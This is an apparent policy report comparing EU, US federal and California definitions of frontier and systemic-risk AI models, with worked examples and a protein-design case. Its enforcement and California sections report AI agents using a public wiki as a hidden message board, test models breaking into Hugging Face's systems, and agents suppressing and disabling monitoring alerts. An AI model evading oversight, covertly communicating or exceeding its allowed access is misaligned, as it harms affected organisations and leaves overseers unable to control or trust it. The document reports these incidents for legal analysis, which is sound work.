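Model B's cumulative training compute, as calculated earlier, is less than 7% of the threshold, so the Act doesn't presume that B has high-impact capabilities. Technology's Legal Edge interprets the guidelines more broadly, saying that smaller variants of a larger model are still general-purpose if the larger one met the test. That makes sense for a compressed copy of A, which comes from A's own training run, but it is less convincing for B, a student with new weights, because the Commission doesn't count the parent's training compute.

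To designate B as a systemic-risk model, the Commission would first have to find that B is general-purpose, which is possible despite its low compute. B's parameters, data and compute would all count against designation. Good benchmark results and many business customers would count in favour, but the Commission would still have to conclude that B's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. B is probably outside the systemic-risk tier, unless A's developer also made it and the Commission treats it as a version of A.

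### Could a protein model qualify?

ESM3 is a family of AI models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords describing its function, and the model predicts the missing parts. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the AI Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way. It argues that the Commission could and should bring ESM3 into the systemic-risk tier by reading the Act more broadly.

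The paper's reason is the risk of biological weapons. It divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. The paper acknowledges that these judgements are subjective and not supported by measurements. Researchers disagree about the size of the risk. Peppin and colleagues (2025), whom the paper cites, think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to it.

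The legal argument has two steps, because the Commission can only put a model in the tier if it is general-purpose to begin with.

**Is ESM3 general-purpose?** Developers can build ESM3 into other products, for example to screen variants of a protein before laboratory tests. Even its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, more than the billion that Recital 98 treats as a sign of generality. ESM3 can generate new sequences, predict structures, find a sequence that would fold into a given structure, label a protein's function and improve a design over several rounds. All these tasks involve proteins, and Qureshi and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't say whether generality within one field is enough to make a model general-purpose.

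The indicative criterion in the Commission's guidelines is less favourable. Qureshi and colleagues say that even the smallest version of ESM3 passes the compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP, with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. But they also give this version 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, which comes to only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP by the standard formula. The higher figure is probably for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and would reach it after about 1.8 trillion tokens, or a little over two passes through the same data.

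| | Smallest ESM3 | Largest ESM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.4 billion | 98 billion |
| Likely training compute | about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP | about 10^24 FLOP |
| Above 10^23 FLOP? | No | Yes |
| Generates language, or pictures from text? | No | No |
| Access | Free download | API with safety filters |

If this is right, the downloadable version meets neither part of the criterion. Qureshi and colleagues worry most about that version because anyone can download it and run it without filters.

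Neither version meets the language-and-image part, because ESM3 produces amino-acid sequences and atomic coordinates. People sometimes call protein sequences a language, but Qureshi and colleagues accept that "language" in the guidelines probably means human language. The guidelines also give models of "physical systems" as an example of what is out of scope.

ESM3 could still be general-purpose if its tasks were varied enough, because failing the guidelines' criterion isn't conclusive. Qureshi and colleagues therefore go further than they need to when they say that a model with no human language "plainly cannot" qualify. They reason that the guidelines exclude even some models that generate song lyrics, but the guidelines exclude those models because they are narrow.

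If ESM3 were general-purpose, the next step, designating it as a systemic-risk model, would be easier. Annex XIII lists "biological sequences" as an example of an input or output type and refers to the state of the art for each modality, so the Commission could compare ESM3 with other protein models instead of with chatbots. Recital 110 also mentions models that lower the barriers to developing weapons. However, the Commission would need up-to-date test results, because the paper's evidence that ESM3 is state of the art comes from a 2024 publication by the model's developers.

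The first step is the weak point, because everything ESM3 does concerns proteins. If several tasks within one science were enough, a weather model that predicts rainfall, wind and storm paths might also qualify, yet the Commission specifically excludes weather models. The reference to biological sequences is also inconclusive, since a general language model may be able to read and write them too. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, expects litigation over whether particular models are general enough.

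ESM3's developer might have another defence, because the Act does not cover models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This defence is less certain because the developer also offers commercial licences, but a drug company that uses ESM3 to look for new medicines is arguably still doing research.

The case against including ESM3 is stronger under the current wording. The Commission could adopt the broader reading, but it would be departing from guidelines it has promised to follow in its enforcement, and it might have to defend the decision in court. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that it revise the guidelines as well, perhaps by adding a test for generality within a specialised field. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. An amendment would take longer but would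 address the problem more directly, because their concern is mostly about what people could do with ESM3 rather than how many different tasks it can perform.

Model C is in much the same position as the largest ESM3 model. Its training compute of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold, so the presumption of systemic risk doesn't apply. It probably isn't general-purpose either, in which case the Commission can't designate it. Under the broader reading, the Commission could designate it, depending on how it compared with other protein models and what harm it made possible.

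### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no such list and no designation under the Act appear to be public. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, but it did so under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

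Outsiders therefore have to guess which models are in the tier. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) treats OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna and Sol as systemic-risk models because they are large and among the most advanced. This inference is reasonable, but it isn't an official classification. The lack of a list also inconveniences companies that modify someone else's model, because the compute threshold that applies to them can depend on whether the original model has systemic risk.

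The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough, according to the European Commission in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

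The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties, so the AI Office must have some working view of who these developers are. But the recipients' names, even if they were public, would not be a reliable list of these developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains that the Commission left some developers out of the security requests because it was already in close contact with them.

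Incidents involving OpenAI's agents soon put the Commission under pressure to do more. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models.

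By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others object that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including the compute figures. At present, a developer that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25 would avoid the presumption of systemic risk.

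Some developers don't engage with the Commission at all, which is another difficulty. The Act requires a published summary of training data for all general-purpose models, but AI Accountability Lab could find one from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. It notes reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is comparable with the larger American models. A missing summary doesn't prove that a developer has also failed to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model. If a developer has failed to do so, the Commission can designate the model without a notification.

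## United States federal definitions since 2023

The United States government has mostly defined advanced AI in executive orders and export rules, which are quicker to write and easier to undo than statutes. Its first definition, from October 2023, lasted less than fifteen months. The second, in an export rule, never took full effect. As of December 2026, the main candidates to replace them are an executive order that doesn't define its central term and bills that Congress hasn't passed.

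### The dual-use foundation model

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. The order sets five conditions that a model must meet to be a "dual-use foundation model". (Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications.)

To meet the order's definition, a model must be trained on broad data and "generally" use self-supervision. It must have at least "tens of billions" of parameters, the only quantity in the definition, though the order leaves unclear whether ten billion is enough. It must also be applicable across a wide range of contexts, a condition much like the EU's "significant generality".

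The fifth condition has no counterpart in the EU's definition of a general-purpose model. The model must perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order gives three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
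- evading human control through deception.

These tasks are only examples, so other dangerous ones could count. A model also qualifies if someone could "easily" modify it to perform well at such tasks.

A model with safeguards can still meet the definition, as in the EU's systemic-risk tier. Users sometimes get around a model's refusals, and anyone who has the weights may be able to remove them by fine-tuning.

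### The reporting thresholds

The order required companies to report to the government on models they were developing that met certain technical conditions. It required the Secretary of Commerce to set these conditions and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was "primarily" biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins.

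Companies also had to report large computing clusters. The interim test covered machines in a single data centre, linked by fast connections, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations but less than 17 minutes to perform 10^23. Companies could therefore train a reportable biological model on a much smaller cluster that they did not have to report.

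The order doesn't explain why it used both a capability list and numbers, but each makes up for a weakness in the other. A company could use the numbers to work out before training whether it would have to report, which it couldn't do with a capability list. The list gave the Secretary a purpose to keep in mind when revising the numbers.

The biological threshold was presumably a thousand times lower because a specialised model can be dangerous with far less training than a general chatbot needs. The word "primarily" was an obvious weakness. A developer that mixed its protein data with a larger amount of ordinary text could argue that the 10^26 threshold applied, even if the model had learned just as much biology.

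| | Meets the 2023 definition? | Above the interim reporting threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | No, 4.8 × 10^25 is below 10^26 |
| Model B | No, it has only 8 billion parameters | No |
| Model C | Probably not, it works in one field | Yes, about 10^24 is above 10^23 |
| System D | Yes, its model is a fine-tuned copy of A | No |

Model A fits the definition, assuming that a leading model is good at least at finding software vulnerabilities. But its developer would not have had to report it, because its efficient training used too little compute. Model C does not fit the definition, but its developer would have had to report it if biological sequences made up most of its training data. The drafters evidently wanted reports on such models even if they weren't general.

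Model B is too small to meet the definition, however much dangerous skill it acquired from A. Model D meets it even though D is a benefits assistant, because a small amount of fine-tuning is unlikely to have erased A's other abilities, and someone with the weights could probably bring them back.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

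### The export rule on model weights

A week before the revocation, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on exports of advanced chips and AI models. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a new control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers don't publish the weights. The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

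Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. The rule also included a "foreign direct product rule", which extends American export controls to some products made abroad with American technology. A developer therefore couldn't count on avoiding the control by training its model in a foreign data centre.

The main exception was for open models. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the rule did not control weights freely available to the public. The rule also created several licence exceptions, including an "Artificial Intelligence Authorization" intended mainly for companies from the United States and close allies.

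Exempting published weights is reasonable in an export control, because a licence requirement can't stop people from copying a file that is already on the internet. But the exemption also let a developer avoid the control by publishing its model's weights, which would give them to everyone the rule was supposed to keep them from. Executive Order 14110's definition did not distinguish between published and unpublished weights. None of the four example systems reached 10^26 operations, so the export rule would not have covered them in any case.

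Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The Trump administration withdrew it that month. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the Bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement.

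### Executive Order 14409 and "covered frontier models"

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which creates a category called the "covered frontier model". A system qualifies based on its cyber capabilities, which agencies are to measure with classified benchmarks. The order asks, but does not require, developers to let the government examine covered models for 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

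The Congressional Research Service points out that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model". It gave agencies until 1 August 2026 to do that.

Because the test measures capability directly, it could cover Model A despite A's modest training compute, and even Model B if B turned out to be good at hacking. It would probably miss Model C, since any danger from C is biological. Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't run it to find out in advance whether their models are covered, and outsiders can't check the government's answer. This matters less while the scheme is voluntary, but would be a serious problem if Congress attached penalties to the same definition.

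The administration has also acted against a particular model without relying on a general definition. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic, which makes Claude, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with Democrat Lori Trahan and four other sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

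The bill defines a foundation model as a model trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This is almost word for word the definition in California's SB 53, which CounselStack reproduces. Unlike the 2023 order, the bill doesn't require a minimum number of parameters or any dangerous ability, and it has no lower threshold for biological models.

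The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification" by the developer. But the bill elsewhere defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. That definition doesn't fit a compute total, because releasing weights uses no training compute. California's version refers to "material" modifications, and the bill's drafters may have replaced "material" with "substantial" without noticing that they had defined "substantial modification" differently.

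The bill is also unclear about what happens when one company fine-tunes another's model. If the original training run counts towards the second company's total, anyone who fine-tunes a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even slightly, has arguably trained a frontier model. The bill has nothing like the EU's one-third rule to prevent this.

A company that has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. Larger companies have more duties:

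| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main additional duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a risk framework and have its compliance audited |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organisation to assess its handling of risk |

A company must meet both financial conditions, so revenue alone does not put a large manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI in the higher tiers. The figures include affiliates, but the bill defines an affiliate as a company linked to another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. That is probably a drafting mistake, but a developer close to a threshold would have reason to take the literal reading seriously.

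None of the example systems is a frontier model under the bill. Model A used less than half the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. B and C used far less, and B would still be below the threshold even if its developer had to count all of A's training compute too. System D adds only 10^21 FLOP to A's total. A's developer would become a frontier developer if it also trained a model that crossed the threshold, but the duties to report on and assess frontier models would still not apply to A.

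The government couldn't correct this by regulation, because the bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute and financial thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these would usually be a reason to lower the compute threshold. By contrast, the European Commission can lower its threshold or designate an individual model below it.

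The bill addresses distillation only through emergency orders. If a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce can issue an emergency order suspending or restricting it. Unless the order says otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the model and to any model "trained, in substantial part," on the original model's outputs after the developer receives the order. An order could therefore cover a student model like B, whatever its training compute.

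But this would not work for B itself, because its teacher, A, isn't a frontier model. The order also binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. An unrelated company that distilled the model on its own might not be bound, and a student model trained before the order would not count as a derived model.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the bill translates Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The framework covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Applied (2026). If the bill keeps that threshold, it would cover Model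 A, which the FRONTIER Act does not cover, but Models B and C would fall outside both.

The Anthropic draft's description of catastrophic risk is close to the FRONTIER Act's. Both refer to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but they differ on the causes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk in the Anthropic draft must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A model that helped someone make a nerve agent could therefore meet the FRONTIER Act's description but not the Anthropic draft's.

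These descriptions matter because they limit when the government can stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The government could therefore do less about each model, even if the draft covers more of them. Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He said the risk thresholds came directly from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them.

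### Would federal definitions displace state ones?

President Trump opposed state regulation of AI in a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A presidential order can't repeal a state law, so the state definitions remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

The FRONTIER Act would override state-law duties on outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The definitions in those laws would remain but would have little effect without the duties attached to them. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and set conditions for their own purchases.

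The bill's effect on state rules for models *below* 10^26 operations is less clear. Its section on state law refers to "an AI model" and defines an AI developer without any compute threshold, which suggests that states could not fill the gap by regulating Model A. But the sections on disclosure and audits depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk from a frontier model. On that reading, a state could still require A's developer to publish its safety tests. The argument is weaker for incident reporting, because that part of the bill covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without using the defined term. A's developer might then have no duty to report incidents to either the federal government or a state.

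An earlier discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for only three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. The FRONTIER Act has no such time limit.

According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would override the same three state laws and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, Cimino said Anthropic would revise this part. The company now wants to make it clearer that states can set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models.

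## Frontier models in California, New York and Illinois law

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's was the first, signed in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the California law, says that the law inspired the frameworks in the other two states. California's definitions therefore matter well beyond California, unless Congress passes one of the federal bills that would override state duties.

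### SB 1047 and its cost test

California first tried to regulate frontier models with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have applied to any "covered model" and set out two ways for a model to qualify.

The first was to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer calculated the cost itself, using the average market price of cloud computing when training began rather than what it actually paid, so a company gained no advantage from having its own data centre or a large discount.

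The bill's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, coincide when 10^18 operations cost $1. At any higher price, every model above 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million. At 50 cents, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the compute threshold, but the cost threshold would have changed only with inflation.

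The second way to become the developer of a new covered model under SB 1047 was to fine-tune an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. If a company did less fine-tuning, its version was generally a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's safety protocol had to address the risks. The EU's one-third rule for modifiers is similar, but its threshold depends on the original model's compute, whereas SB 1047's was fixed.

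The clause on derivatives seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covered copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative under that clause. Most fine-tuning costs less than that, including the kind that removes a model's refusals. Another clause, on copies combined with other software, might have covered some of these copies.

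SB 1047 had no generality requirement. A model that only designed proteins would have qualified if it was large and expensive enough.

In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His objections were at least partly that the bill covered too little, yet the law he signed a year later kept the 10^26 threshold and reserved its main duties for companies with high revenue. The legislature conceded in that law's findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need more legislation.

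### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since the start of 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model, designed for general output, that was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act's definition is almost the same. Because SB 53 requires generality, it probably wouldn't cover a very large protein model, though SB 1047 would have.

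The compute total includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, so a model can become a frontier model after its release. Model A's developer has used 4.8 × 10^25 operations and could use up to 5.2 × 10^25 more without exceeding the threshold. The Act counts "computing for" reinforcement learning and doesn't limit this to the arithmetic that updates the weights, so the computing used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning probably counts too. The European Commission's guidelines leave that question open for the EU's 10^23 threshold.

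A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use enough compute of its own to meet the 10^26 test. A company that adapts someone else's model with little compute is therefore not covered. If System D's maker had fine-tuned a frontier model instead of A, its own 10^21 operations would still have left it far below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act is unclear about such companies.

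The same wording creates a gap when two companies share the training. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so nobody would have to report on it.

A *large* frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates include any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same owner. An AI laboratory inside a conglomerate therefore has to count the whole group's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. (A later section discusses how companies might restructure to avoid this.) A developer whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2026 doesn't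 become large until January 2027.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model on release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments on release | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
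| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

As the last row shows, the Act's civil penalty applies only to developers that meet the revenue test. A start-up could train a frontier model with investors' money long before it had $500 million in revenue. It would have to report a serious incident, but it wouldn't face the civil penalty if it failed to do so.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions have a wider scope. They forbid frontier developers of any size to retaliate against employees in safety roles who report certain dangers, and they let those employees sue. They also define catastrophic risk in terms of *foundation* models instead of frontier models. If A's developer became a frontier developer by training a second, larger model, an employee who warned of a catastrophic danger from A would be protected, even though the company would not have to publish anything about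 A.

### How the bill became narrower

An earlier version of SB 53 covered more developers because it defined a "large developer" by a compute threshold alone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

The committee's September 2025 analysis lists the changes that followed, which the committee said addressed opponents' concerns. The revenue threshold rose to $500 million, although companies below it kept the lighter duties shown in the table. The bill stopped covering foundation models below the compute threshold. The changes also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

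Two of the changes have particularly affected how the law works. The attorney general lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and the Department of Technology must instead make recommendations each year. Some kinds of safety incident also became reportable only if they caused actual harm.

The same analysis lists DeepSeek's R1 as one of four examples of modern frontier models. R1's base model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the standard formula, or roughly 3% of California's threshold. The committee was presumably using "frontier model" more loosely than the bill defines it.

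### Why the law did not reach the Hugging Face incident

SB 53 had been in force for about seven months when OpenAI models undergoing internal testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed the incident, even though it fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Politico.

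People have given three explanations for the gap: the models were still under development, they were below the compute threshold, or developers don't have to report that kind of incident. The text of the Act supports the third explanation.

The Act has no general exemption for models under development. Developers' frameworks must cover risks from internal use, and an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use, which implies that such incidents are reportable. However, developers don't have to publish their report on a new model until they make it available to others, and a model partway through training isn't a frontier model until its training has used more than 10^26 operations. Neither limit excludes a finished model merely because its developer is still testing it.

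The compute threshold is harder to rule out. KQED reports that OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it hadn't yet released, but neither OpenAI nor the state seems to have published how much compute was used to train them. If both took fewer than 10^26 operations, OpenAI had no duty to report, because the Act only encourages reports about smaller foundation models.

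But the incident would probably have escaped the law even if the models had been ten times over the threshold. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

| Critical safety incident | Does the Hugging Face incident fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No, there were no reported injuries |
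| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, the damage was far too small |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | No, for lack of any reported injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk, covered in the second row, specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But it also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face intrusion, in which the company found that intruders had accessed five customer datasets, does not appear to meet that threshold.

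The fourth category provides the best argument that OpenAI was required to report, because it doesn't require any harm. The category excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the models were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. That exclusion probably doesn't help OpenAI much, since a test of hacking skill isn't designed to make a model deceive its developer. The bigger difficulty for the argument is that escaping from an isolated network isn't necessarily deception, since a model can exploit a security flaw without lying to anyone.

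California also considered the incident to be below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In September, the Governor asked in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) for advice on changing the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". This wording implies that the law already covers the companies but defines an incident too narrowly. It doesn't prove that the models involved exceeded 10^26 operations, because a company needs only one frontier model to be a frontier developer.

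SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the incident. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm in one of several ways, such as a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls. The requirement would have applied even if no harm occurred, but the models would still have had to meet the compute and cost tests. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

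Some later events may fit the fourth category better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This looks much more like subverting a developer's monitoring, although the state would also have to show deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk.

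Other parts of SB 53 apply to OpenAI even if no incident has occurred. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that the company hadn't published risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. A large frontier developer that doesn't follow its own framework can face a penalty under the Act.

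On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the incident under much older and more general law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance. Neither depends on training compute or revenue, so the attorney general doesn't have to prove that any model was a frontier model. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the state also seeks court orders and any profits from the alleged violations.

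The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

### Proposals to widen the law

In August 2026, before the suit, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had wanted the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

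OpenAI now wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. A serious incident would be conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. This definition would cover what happened to Hugging Face, and it doesn't require deaths or billion-dollar losses. It wouldn't cover a model that only interfered with its own developer's monitoring, a risk OpenAI proposes to address with stronger internal security throughout development. The proposal applies to "frontier models", so unless the legislature also changed the definition of that term, the law would still exclude a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if it hacked other companies.

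The governor's order led to recommendations on 18 November that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations would also widen incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

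The governor's summary doesn't propose a new figure to replace 10^26. Taken literally, standards for "all AI developers" would apply regardless of the threshold, so the makers of Models A and B would both have to meet them, as would every start-up with a small chatbot. But the same summary describes the oversight as being for "powerful AI models". Any bill based on the recommendations would have to specify whether it covers all developers or only those with powerful models. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

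A new California bill uses a ranking instead of a fixed threshold. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that it would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories and limit the share of their computing power they can devote to recursive self-improvement. A ranking can't go out of date as a fixed number can, because there will always be a top five. But a laboratory's status would depend partly on what its competitors did, so it might not know in advance whether it was covered. The sixth laboratory would also be exempt, even if it was only slightly behind the fifth.

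### The review of California's definitions

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review three definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The aim is for "frontier model" to cover models at the frontier of development, for "frontier developer" to cover the companies at that frontier, and for "large frontier developer" to cover those with ample resources. The department has to take five considerations into account:

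- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules;
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies;
- how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it, preferably before training or release;
- how complicated it is to decide whether the law covers a company or model;
- whether outsiders can check the answer.

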